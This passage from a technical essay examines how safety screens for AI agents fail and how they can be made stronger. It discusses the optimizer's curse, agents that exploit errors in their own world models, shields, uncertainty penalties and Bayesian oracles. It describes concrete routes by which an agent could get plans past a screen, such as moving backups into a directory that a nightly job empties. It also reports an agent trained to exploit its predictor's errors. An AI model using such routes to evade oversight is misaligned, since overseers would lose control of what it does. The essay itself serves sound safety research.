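Search is still useful despite the curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) splits the best candidate's apparent lead over the average into a real part and a part due to error. If $h^2$ is the share of the spread in the estimates that comes from real differences, then the real part is a fraction $h^2$ of the lead. With $h^2 = 0.5$, a plan that looks 2.5 minutes better than average is really about 1.25 minutes better.

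A designer who knew $h^2$ could shrink every prediction toward the average by that factor. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian correction, which removes the optimizer's curse if its assumptions hold. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. When the model is used as a screen, a value of $h^2$ measured on ordinary plans also may not hold for the plans that an agent finds after a long search.

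A pass mark also creates a bias, even if the agent submits only one plan. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a candidate whose true value is one standard deviation below the mark. The candidate's estimate is unbiased overall, but when the candidate passes, the estimate is too favourable by 1.53 standard deviations on average. The six-minute plan is such a candidate. It passes only 16% of the time, and when it does, its average prediction is about four and a half minutes.

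### Policies that exploit their own model

In the table above, the agent benefits from errors that happen to favour a plan. A search that gets feedback can also move toward the places where the model is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the central vulnerability of agents that learn or plan inside a learned model.

Ha and Schmidhuber reported a well-known early case, in which they trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a Doom level. The agent has to dodge fireballs, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. In early experiments, it found ways of moving that don't work in the real game. These movements stopped the model's monsters from firing during some runs, and could make a fireball vanish as it started to form.

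To fix this, they made the model's predictions more random by raising a setting called temperature. They trained an agent at each temperature and tested it in the real game, where an agent that acts at random survives for 210 steps on average.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
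| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The search may have had little to do with the high score in the first row, though people often cite it as the clearest case of exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the model almost always predicts the most likely outcome, and its monsters never fire whatever the agent does, so nearly any agent would have scored well. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because that agent had to find the particular movements that produced the error. At 1.15 and above, the model was harder to survive in than the real game, so the agent had less to gain from the model's errors.

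*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. The theorem doesn't imply that a given search will find such a reversal, or that the reversal will involve harm. The paper also derives a horizon within which an agent can avoid a weaker form of exploitation.

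Short horizons may explain why some systems show little exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted with actual returns for an agent that swings up a two-part pendulum, and finds only small differences over 30 test episodes. The paper suggests this is because the agent predicts only a short way ahead and makes a new plan after every step, so it can correct for earlier errors. The comparison covers only one task, and replanning wouldn't help after an irreversible action, such as deleting a backup.

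### A 2026 case from automated research

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's predictions became less reliable as an agent was trained to score well on them. The agent, Qwen3.8-27B, proposed changes to the way researchers train small language models. A real test of one proposal can take 45 hours of GPU time, so a second language model, GPT-6-Sol, read the records of 100 real experiments and predicted each proposal's benefit. The researchers then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and used the predicted benefit as the main part of the score.

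At several points in training, they ran the agent's current proposals for real, four in each of 60 test situations, and checked how often the predictions ranked pairs of proposals correctly. The predictions ranked 72% of pairs correctly at step 16 but 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. GPT-6-Sol and its records stayed the same throughout. Only the proposals had changed, and among the new ones a higher prediction tended to mean a worse result.

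For example, the agent proposed changing how much text a small model called NanoChat processes between updates during training. None of the 100 records covered this change. GPT-6-Sol gave it a score between +0.7 and +1.25, but the change's real score was about −1.46. The share of the agent's NanoChat proposals that included it rose from about 30% at first to 79% by step 64.

Training against a fixed model still produced real improvement. In a version with 200 fixed records, the agent's proposals went from making the small models worse on average to making them better. A flawed model can therefore be useful to a researcher who cares about the average result, but it is a poor basis for a safety screen if it still passes harmful plans that the agent has learned to prefer.

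### When the agent knows more than its screen

Lin and colleagues' agent didn't need to understand where GPT-6-Sol was wrong, because training rewarded it for exploiting the errors anyway. An agent with a more detailed world model than its screen can use reasoning to find plans that the screen wrongly passes. The server's screen tracks only files and free space, but the agent may also know about scheduled jobs, storage volumes and the cloud account. If two plans have the same effect on the files and free space, the screen passes both or rejects both, whatever else they do.

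Suppose the screen rejects the plan to delete the old backups. The agent knows that a nightly job empties the temporary directory, so it proposes to move the backups there. In the screen's model, the files remain on the disk and the plan passes. By morning the job has deleted them and freed the space. The agent could also erase the contents of every backup file, which leaves the number of files unchanged. It can find such plans without intending to lose the backups, just by searching for one that frees space and passes. A screen that explains each rejection, as Chen and colleagues' does, makes the search shorter.

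In the screen's model, the nightly-job plan frees no space, so an agent with the same model would have no reason to propose it. The agent is evidently relying on something that the screen's model lacks, and a designer could flag such plans for a fuller check. This would also flag many harmless plans, and it would miss the emptying of files, which frees space in both models.

Greater knowledge can also prevent harm. An agent that knows about the nightly job can avoid leaving backups in the temporary directory, if it gives any weight to keeping them. The screen can't give the agent that motive, because it can't tell whether a plan uses the knowledge to prevent harm or to cause it. An agent could also try to deceive its screen, but none of the effects described here depends on that.

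One proposal is to restrict the agent itself to simple models. An agent that knows only about files and free space can't account for a nightly job in its plans. People could also read the agent's model, which might be too simple to represent a way of evading the agent's overseers.

The objection is that a model simple enough to be safe may be too simple to be useful. The proposal succeeds only if the agent's model can be simple enough for people to understand and to keep the agent from forming elaborate strategies, yet complex enough for the agent to do its work. This is very likely possible for a narrow job such as compressing logs, but nobody has shown that it is possible for difficult work, such as research that produces new knowledge. If it isn't, restricting the model amounts to deciding not to build the more capable agent.

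A simple agent can also do harm by accident. It may put the backups in the temporary directory without knowing what happens there. It can also still exploit errors in the model it has. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent did this even though it chose its actions with a formula with only 1,088 adjustable numbers. It could find the errors because training gave it thousands of attempts and it could read the model's internal state.

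### Reducing the pressure on the screen

The simplest remedy is to let the agent consider fewer candidates. In the selection example, cutting the number of candidates from 100 to 10 lowers the chance of a harmful choice from 63% to 10%. The optimizer's curse shrinks less, from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.5. Fewer candidates also mean fewer good plans, so the agent will do worse at its task. The limit is also hard to enforce, because a language model can consider and discard many plans before it submits one. Each revision after a rejection counts as another candidate.

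Training involves far more candidate plans than any single task. Lin and colleagues' agent produced about 24,600 proposals in 96 training steps. A developer can keep the screen's verdicts out of training, so that the agent gets no reward for passing, but the verdicts can still influence later agents indirectly. If the developer trains a new agent on logs of completed tasks, those logs contain only plans that passed. Choosing the version of an agent with the fewest rejections also selects for passing the screen. Keeping the verdicts out of training has a drawback, since an agent that never learns from its rejections will keep proposing plans that the screen correctly rejects.

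A designer can also choose a plan with one model and evaluate it with another. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, its prediction for the chosen plan isn't subject to the curse, because those errors didn't affect the choice. But two models that both leave out the nightly job will make the same mistake. And if the agent can keep revising the plan until it passes the second model's check, that model's errors also affect which plan is chosen.

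### Correcting the model with real outcomes

To remedy this, Lin and colleagues updated the predictor as the agent changed. At each of three points in training, they took about 30 to 40 of the proposals GPT-6-Sol rated highest, ran them as real experiments, and added the results to the predictor's records. The 100 extra experiments covered about 0.4% of the proposals the agent generated.

The researchers then extended the training to step 128 and added a fourth update, for a total of 136 extra experiments. With all four updates, the predictions still ranked 61% of pairs correctly at step 128, compared with 37% without any. Part of that difference could have come from the two agents proposing different things, so the researchers also scored the same proposals with both sets of records. The predictions ranked 44% of pairs correctly with the old records and 61% with the new ones. The NanoChat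 change was among the first proposals the researchers ran. It made the small model worse in five of seven trials. GPT-6-Sol then lowered the change's score to −1.66, and by step 64 the change made up only 8% of the agent's NanoChat proposals.

Lin and colleagues also tried running proposals picked at random. The random picks missed the NanoChat change in the first round, and the change's share reached 80% before a later round corrected it. At step 96, the agent's average real gain was 10.8 thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of how well the small models predict text), compared with 17.1 when they ran the top-rated proposals.

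The difference in that comparison may be due in large part to one unrepresentative experiment. It comes entirely from OLMo-3, one of the four families of small models in this test. One randomly chosen experiment on OLMo-3 happened to show a large benefit from a change that was usually harmful, and the agent then proposed that change in more than half of the OLMo-3 test cases. Running top-rated proposals is still a sensible policy, because training is about to reinforce them.

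Even with the updates, the predictions were unreliable. Between 30% and 36% of the proposals that the updated predictor favoured were actually below their group's average. The updates also took time to work, and the agent's use of the NanoChat change kept rising after the first one before peaking at 45%.

Robotics researchers use related methods. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes one system that keeps updating its world model along with the agent, and another that limits which of the model's predictions the agent can learn from. The survey notes that a strict limit discards useful predictions, while a loose one lets in situations the model can't predict.

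For a safety screen, the equivalent would be to run the passing plans that the agent most prefers. Lin and colleagues could test proposals freely because a bad one wasted only computing time. An administrator can't run a plan on the live server to find out whether it destroys the last backup, so the trial needs an isolated copy of the server that includes the nightly job. The trials also correct only false passes. If rejected plans are never run, there are no outcomes to show which rejections were wrong, and the model may become more accurate about passing plans while staying just as wrong about the others.

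## What would make a pass count as evidence of safety?

A pass is evidence that a plan is safe only if the screen's model errs towards predicting harm on the plans the agent submits, not just on average. If the model is proven never to underestimate harm for a class of plans, every plan in that class that passes is harmless, no matter how many others the agent tried first.

Researchers have tried four ways to build a model whose passes count as evidence of safety: including every outcome they can't rule out, adding a penalty where the model is uncertain, taking the worst case over several hypotheses, and proving properties of an explicit world model. All four can reject harmless plans, sometimes nearly all of them.

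### Shields

A shield is a program that blocks any action that could lead an agent to break a safety rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from the safety rule and a coarse model of the environment. The model must allow everything the real environment can do, and it may allow more.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The agent is learning to save energy. Nobody knows how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the shield doesn't need that information.

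The method treats the problem as a game between the agent and the environment:

1. A program combines the safety rule and the coarse model into one set of situations. The tank has 602.
2. It marks every situation that breaks the rule as lost.
3. It also marks every situation from which the environment can force a loss whatever the agent does, and repeats this until it finds no more.
4. While the agent runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a lost situation.

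The resulting shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Up to six litres could flow in before the agent can close the valve again, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds four litres, because three could drain away after the valve closes.

A shield that looks only a few steps ahead needs less computation, but its passes are weaker evidence of safety. Suppose it looks one second ahead and the tank contains 97 litres. It lets the agent open the valve, since the level can't exceed 99 litres within a second. The agent must then either leave the valve open and risk an overflow, or close it too soon and break the three-second rule. Looking three seconds ahead is enough for this tank, because by then the agent can switch the valve again. For a car driving towards a cliff, the shield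 must look further ahead than the time the car needs to stop.

Like any model with a short horizon, such a shield treats everything beyond that horizon as safe. On the server, it would miss the nightly job that empties the temporary directory unless its horizon extended to that night.

The guarantee also fails if the environment does something the coarse model doesn't allow. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, an observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the agent, and the shield then permits every action. That is reasonable in a proof, which covers only environments that fit the model. A designer of a real screen would want such an observation, such as a leak in the tank, to stop the agent.

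Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. Any excess caution therefore comes from the coarse model. For example, if the server's model allows a restart to take anywhere from one to twenty minutes, a shield with a five-minute limit blocks every restart.

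A shield of this kind also ignores how improbable an outcome is. If each restart has an independent 5% chance of hanging, ten in a row will all hang about once in ten trillion attempts, but the shield still blocks the plan if that outcome would break a rule. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) is part of a line of work on guarantees about the probability of a violation.

Some shields replace a blocked action with a safe one. If the agent then receives the reward for the replacement, it has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action, so the shield has to stay in place after training. In some environments no shield exists. In the power plant whose exchangers can all fail at once, every action leaves some chance of disaster, so a shield would have to block them all.

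### Penalties for uncertainty

A designer can't list every possible outcome for a large learned model, but can try to estimate where the model is likely to be wrong. *MOPO* (2020) does this for an agent that learns from a fixed set of records and can't gather more. The agent trains inside a learned model, with a lower reward wherever the model is uncertain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form of the penalty:

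$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, $u(s,a)$ is the model's estimated uncertainty there, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The agent then prefers actions whose results the model can predict well.

A screen would add the penalty to the predicted harm instead:

$$L^{+}(p) = L_M(p) + \lambda \sum_k u(s_k, a_k).$$

If the penalty is always at least as large as the model's understatement of harm, then $L_W(p) \le L^{+}(p)$ and every pass is correct. *MOPO* proves a guarantee about reward under the similar condition that $u$ is a valid estimate of the model's error. The trained agent can then do as well as any policy that stays where the uncertainty is small, apart from a loss that grows with that uncertainty.

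Nobody can check the condition directly. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that calculating the model's true error would require the real environment's probabilities, which are unknown. Designers therefore use a substitute, usually by training several models on the same records and measuring how much their predictions disagree. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls such measures heuristics, although the theory needs a true upper bound.

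Suppose five models predict that a restart will take 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 minutes. The average is 2 minutes and the standard deviation is about 1.1. The penalised prediction is 4.2 minutes with $\lambda = 2$, so the plan passes the five-minute limit, but 5.3 minutes with $\lambda = 3$, so the screen rejects it. The right value of $\lambda$ can't be determined from the five predictions.

The method is weakest when all the models make the same mistake. If no restart in the logs hung, all five may predict one minute, and the penalty almost disappears. The same happens if none of the models has a variable for the nightly job.

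The penalty can also be too large. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that *MOPO*'s method often fails to match expert performance even when the records contain it. The method is still useful in practice, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses an adapted version to train policies for real robots. A penalty that makes a robot more reliable is good for training, but passing a screen that uses it doesn't prove that a plan is safe.

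### A pessimistic agent and its mentor

If a designer doesn't know which world model is right, an agent can keep several and choose its policy by the worst case among them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent of this kind. It starts with a list of possible world models, gives each a prior probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes the world. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold $\beta$. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

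The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy that the designers already trust. It does so when every option has a worst-case value of zero, and sometimes when it estimates that the mentor could do much better.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause an event that has never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, for example the loss of the last backup. Let $\mu_E$ be a model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. If the agent gives $\mu_E$ a prior probability of $w(\mu_E)$, the chance that it never causes the first occurrence of $E$ is at least

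$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ makes the same predictions as the true model, so observations can't distinguish the two. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps $\mu_E$ among the models it considers. Causing $E$ has a value of zero in $\mu_E$, so the agent either chooses another action or asks the mentor.

The designers don't have to define $E$, or even think of it, as long as the agent's class of models includes $\mu_E$. This is a great advantage over a hand-written screen.

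But the guarantee requires extreme caution. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could make the decisions for a while first, which would raise the probability of the true model. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent tends to avoid anything new. It also covers only first occurrences, so if the mentor has already deleted a last backup once, the guarantee no longer applies to the agent deleting another.

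Such an agent could still be useful. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of its asking for help falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor chooses heads or tails at random and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. These results hold only in the limit, so nobody knows how long the mentor would have to help. The agent also needs a mentor who never causes the catastrophe, a list of models that includes the true world, and, for a realistic list, far more computation than anyone has.

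### A screen that uses the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar mathematics to build a screen. The screen keeps a list of theories about the world and updates their probabilities as data $D$ arrive. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The screen rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts a chance of harm above a threshold.

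Let $i^*$ be the true theory, $P(i^*)$ its prior probability, and $I^\alpha$ the set of plausible theories. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, i^*, D) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, i, D)$$

at every step and for every action $x$ in its context. The proof is short. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below $\delta P(i^*)$ is at most $\delta$. As long as it doesn't, the true theory's probability is above $\alpha$, so the theory belongs to the plausible set. The highest prediction in a set that contains the true theory can't be lower than the true theory's own.

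The data don't have to be independent samples, which matters because an agent's own actions affect what it observes. But the true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero, and the screen must compute the probabilities exactly.

Suppose the agent wants to delete the old backups on the server, and three hypotheses about the second backup remain:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Chance that no working backup remains |
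|---|---|---|
| The second backup works | 92% | 0% |
| The second backup is corrupt | 7% | 100% |
| A nightly job will delete it | 1% | 100% |

The average chance of harm is 8%, so a screen that applied a 10% threshold to the average would pass the plan. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the corrupt backup is a plausible hypothesis and the highest chance of harm is 100%, so the screen rejects the plan. With $\alpha = 0.1$, only the first hypothesis is plausible, and the plan passes.

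The agent can respond to the rejection by restoring the second backup on a spare machine. If that works, the plan passes at $\alpha = 0.05$, because the nightly job's probability of about 1% is too low to count. At $\alpha = 0.005$ the screen would still reject the plan, and the agent would have to check the job schedule too. A cautious screen is much less burdensome if its rejections identify facts that the agent can check safely.

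Checking facts doesn't remove every false rejection. Bengio and colleagues warn that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm from harmless actions. They leave open how to limit the resulting caution but suggest using a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter do.

### What the cautious screen did in a test

Bengio and colleagues tested their screen in a small game that lasts up to 25 turns. On each turn, an agent picks one of ten actions whose average payoffs it doesn't know. If a payoff exceeds a limit, an explosion ends the game, so the most profitable actions are also the most dangerous. The agent considers 1,024 possible payoff rules and initially treats them as equally probable.

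When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the screen rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the screen rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, the screen performed about as well as one that used the average over theories.

The theorem gives little support to those middle settings. With 1,024 equally probable theories, it guarantees nothing unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.001, and a 99% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00001. In this game, the screen therefore blocks nearly everything at the settings with a strong guarantee.

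The test also shows why the number of overestimates is a poor measure of safety. At large values of $\alpha$, the screen overestimated harm much more often than the theorem required, but the overestimates came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of harm, the screen usually underestimated it.

Even if the estimated risk of each action is perfectly accurate, a pass doesn't show that the whole plan is safe if the threshold is too high. If each action has an independent 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm at least once in 25 actions is about 93%. To keep that total below 1%, the threshold would have to be about 0.04% per action.

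### When the true theory is not on the list

A bound over a list of theories can fail if the true theory isn't on the list. In that case, with independent data, the probability concentrates on the theories that best match the distribution of the observations. Such a theory may predict the server's logs very well and still be wrong about whether a backup would restore. Cohen and Hutter address this by including every model that a computer could in principle approximate. Assuming that the list contains the truth is then almost harmless, but the calculation is impossible. A practical screen needs a shorter list, and someone has to argue that it covers the facts relevant to the harm.

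Faulty records of harm cause a related problem. One theory may describe when harm happens, while another describes when a monitoring tool reports it. The two make the same predictions as long as the tool works, so no amount of data collected during that time can separate them. Both theories stay plausible under Bengio and colleagues' screen if $\alpha$ is small enough. The screen can then reject the agent's first attempt to tamper with the tool, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm.

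In a practical version, a neural network would estimate the probabilities, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with estimating the probabilities efficiently and finding the most cautious plausible theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites their result and proposes a "Scientist AI" as a safer alternative to autonomous agents. Bengio, MacDermott and two of their co-authors on the Bayesian paper list an affiliation with LawZero, an organisation in Montréal.

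### Proving a property of an explicit world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David "Davidad" Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, describes systems with three parts: a world model, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the AI system's effects in the model are acceptable, or puts a bound on the probability that they aren't.

The paper ranks each part by how much safety it would provide. The ranking for world models runs from having none, through trained black-box simulators, to models that experts have audited and models proven to summarise the laws of physics correctly. For a strong guarantee, the verifier must at least calculate how much of the range of possible cases it has left unchecked, which ordinary testing doesn't do.

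A proof covers every case the model allows, so a small model can sometimes be enough to prove a lot. Suppose the backups are on a separate volume, and the agent's account has no permission to write to it. A model that tracks only volumes and permissions is enough to prove that no sequence of the agent's commands, including those in scripts nobody has read, will change the backups. An attempt at this proof for PocketOS would have failed, and the failure would have revealed the danger to the backups.

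The obvious objection is that a proof covers only the model. The permission system may have a flaw, or the agent may find another account's password. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that designers should include the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in the world with probability at least

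$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If the simplified model has an independent $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ chance of error at each step, the chance that it gets every step of a plan right is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. This error rate must also hold for the plans the agent finds by searching, not just for ordinary ones.

The paper also recommends monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong. This helps only if the warning comes before the irreversible step. For example, if the server's disk fills up in a way that is inconsistent with the model, a monitor could stop the agent and call the administrator. A self-driving car can't just switch off its controller in traffic, so it needs a trustworthy backup controller that can bring it to a safe state.

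Nobody can predict people's behaviour accurately, so the paper suggests a model of people that allows a set of possible behaviours. The verifier then has to check the safety statement against each of them. This is the same idea as a shield's coarse model, and it can cause the same excess caution.

### Can a coarse model of the world be enough?

Davidad's earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture, applied this approach on a much larger scale. Advanced AI systems would help people build a formal model of the world covering many sciences. A powerful AI would run on isolated hardware and could only propose policies inside that model. Its developers would use a policy only after verifying that it avoided catastrophic outcomes. Davidad thought the project would be one of humanity's largest scientific efforts but still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

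Supporters argue that the model can be coarse because it only has to rule out disasters. Davidad's example is that people can protect their hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. Many harm constraints may have simple sufficient conditions like this one, such as "the agent can't write to the backup volume."

Critics doubt that such conditions exist for the work people would want from a very capable AI. One critic with years of experience in quantum-chemistry simulation objected that simulating a cube of material one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. Even then, researchers can't reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor. If an AI designed a new material or a nanoscale machine, a coarse model might not distinguish a safe design from a dangerous one.

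The same question arises with software. Must the model contain every unknown flaw in the operating system to guarantee that an agent won't exploit one? Supporters reply that the model can reject any action for which it can't rule out an exploit, and that training would then favour simple actions that are easy to verify. Critics answer that nobody has shown how to do this without rejecting most useful actions. One critic proposed a robot factory as a minimum test of usefulness and doubted that anyone could prove one safe.

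*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers two further replies. The first is that an AI can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if it can predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is somewhat persuasive for deliberate takeovers, but an agent can also destroy a database because it predicts badly. And an accurate model inside a neural network may not be one that people can inspect or verify. The second reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model makes them visible. That is a good reason to write the model down, but the assumptions could still be false.

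The dispute is therefore mostly about how many useful plans have a simple proof of safety. On the server, protecting the backups barely limits the agent, which can still compress logs and delete caches. The five-minute limit is harder to guarantee. If a coarse model can't rule out a restart that hangs, the only provably safe policy is never to restart the database. An AI that does open-ended research would probably have to give up useful actions much more often to stay provably safe under a coarse model.

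Davidad later became a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, where his Safeguarded AI programme received about $74 million over four years. Much of its early work was on mathematical foundations. About two years after the plan's publication, a supporter who had helped explain it publicly said his main concern was the lack of prototypes. ARIA has since invited proposals for small, self-contained demonstrations in settings such as Atari games. A game's rules can be written down completely, so a demonstration in a game can test the verifier but not whether a coarse model of the real world is good enough.

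## How is a screen checked against fuller simulation and real outcomes?

To find out how often a screen is wrong, testers compare its verdicts with a more accurate reference, such as a more detailed simulator, an isolated copy of the real system, or records of plans that agents have already carried out. All of these references have errors too, so the comparison doesn't always show whether the screen was right.

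### What the reference can get wrong

Even a detailed simulator can be wrong, and it may be least accurate in dangerous situations. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators* (Cutler, Walsh and How, 2014) describes a simulator of a small remote-controlled car, with tyre behaviour estimated from tests of the real car. The simulator's errors grew above about 2 metres per second and when the wheels slipped a lot. The car was choosing among speeds from 2.0 to 3.5 metres per second, so the simulator was less accurate at most of the available speeds, and especially during the skids that a safety test would need to detect.

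A fast simulator can also have the same errors as the detailed one it is checked against, because designers often build it by simplifying the detailed one. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) lists several ways to do this, such as ignoring some physical effects or fitting a fast statistical model to the detailed simulator's output. Anything the detailed simulator leaves out, such as the server's nightly job, is then missing from both, so their agreement shows only that the simplification lost nothing further.

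Whether a simulator counts as detailed depends on what it is compared with. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian. The simulator they used as the detailed reference in three tests was the simpler one in the fourth, where they compared it with a version that had a simulated laser scanner.

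An isolated copy runs the real software but contains only what the tester copied. If a tester had copied PocketOS's system but put the backups on a separate volume, the deletion would have left them intact in the test but destroyed them in reality. A copy with only a small sample of the database may restart in seconds when the real system takes ten minutes. The isolation can also fail. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that misconfigured tests let Anthropic's models break into real organisations' systems.

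Records of real runs don't have these gaps, because they show what happened with every other program and person at work. But they contain no outcomes for plans that the screen rejected, and they miss harm that nobody has noticed yet, such as the loss of a backup that nobody has needed. A near miss can also look like a success in these records. If an administrator happened to stop a hanging restart after four minutes, the log shows a plan that kept within its limit.

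### An audit of 1,000 plans

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 plans for servers like the one in the running example. The screen rejects 100 and passes 900. The agent carries out all 900, and nine of them do harm.

The administrator now knows that 1% of the plans that passed were harmful, but not what share of all harmful plans the screen caught. That share could be anywhere from 0 of 9, if none of the 100 rejected plans was harmful, to 100 of 109, or about 92%, if all of them were. The share of harmless plans it rejected is also unknown, and could be anywhere from zero to about 10%.

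To estimate how many of the 100 rejected plans were harmful, the administrator picks 40 at random and runs them on an isolated copy of the system. Thirty prove harmful. If that share holds for all 100, about 75 were harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 75 (estimate) | 25 (estimate) | 100 |
| Passed | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

The screen therefore catches about 75/84 = 89% of harmful plans and rejects about 25/916 = 2.7% of harmless ones. The administrator could not estimate either figure without the sample of rejected plans.

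The 25 wrongly rejected plans make up a quarter of all rejections. An administrator deciding whether to believe a particular rejection needs that figure rather than the 2.7%, which measures how often the screen rejects good plans.

The audit can also disprove a bound. If the designer claimed that the model never overstates harm, one harmless plan among the 40 is enough to refute the claim, and there are ten. The nine harmful passes refute the opposite claim, that the model never understates harm. (A designer might reply that the isolated copy hid the harm in those ten plans, which is worth checking before anyone changes the model.)

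With 40 trials of rejected plans, the 95% interval for the share that are harmful runs from about 60% to 86%. Across that range, the catch rate varies only from 87% to 91%, while the false-rejection rate varies from 1.5% to 4.3%. More trials would therefore mostly help narrow the range for the false-rejection rate.

The catch rate depends more on the nine harmful plans that the screen passed. Nine is a small count, and a screen that passes an average of 17 harmful plans per batch, catching about 82%, will occasionally pass only nine. Unnoticed harm can also make the measured catch rate too high. If another nine of the passed plans deleted a last backup that nobody has yet tried to restore, the actual catch rate is about 81%.

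The 40 plans also have to be a random sample. If an administrator instead tests the plans whose rejection looks most doubtful, they will probably find more false rejections than average. Those results can help with repairing the screen, but they can't be used to estimate its error rate. The figures also cover only the audited plans, so they may not hold for an agent that searches for plans that pass the screen.

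### How much do 300 clean runs prove?

A designer may have no harmful passes to count. Suppose that 300 passed plans have run and none did harm. If each passed plan does harm with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give 300 clean runs at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%.$$

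The 300 clean runs are consistent with a harm rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a 1% rate, an agent that carries out 1,000 plans a day would do harm about ten times a day. In the audit, 1% of the plans the screen passed were harmful, and that screen would have about a one in twenty chance of producing 300 clean runs.

As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate of harmful plans after $n$ clean runs is $3/n$. Testers need about 3,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. One harmful plan in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

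The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future ones. If all 300 plans ran on servers with a good second backup, deleting the backup folder never destroyed the last copy, so the clean record is almost no evidence of safety on a server without a second backup. Three hundred runs on 300 servers are also much better evidence than 300 runs on the same server.

### Correcting many cheap runs with a few expensive ones

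Full checks take a lot of computation, but testers can learn more from each one by combining it with results from the simplified model. They run a few plans in both the reference model and the simplified model, run many more in the simplified model alone, and use its predictions to correct for chance differences between the few plans and the larger set. Statisticians call this the method of control variates. Khairy and Balaprakash (2022), in *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, use it to estimate how well an agent's actions will turn out.

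Let $W_i$ be the harm that plan $i$ does in the reference and $Z_i$ the harm that the cheap model predicts for the same plan. Let $\mu_Z$ be the model's average prediction over all plans, which testers can establish with thousands of cheap runs. For $n$ plans that have run in both, the estimated average harm is

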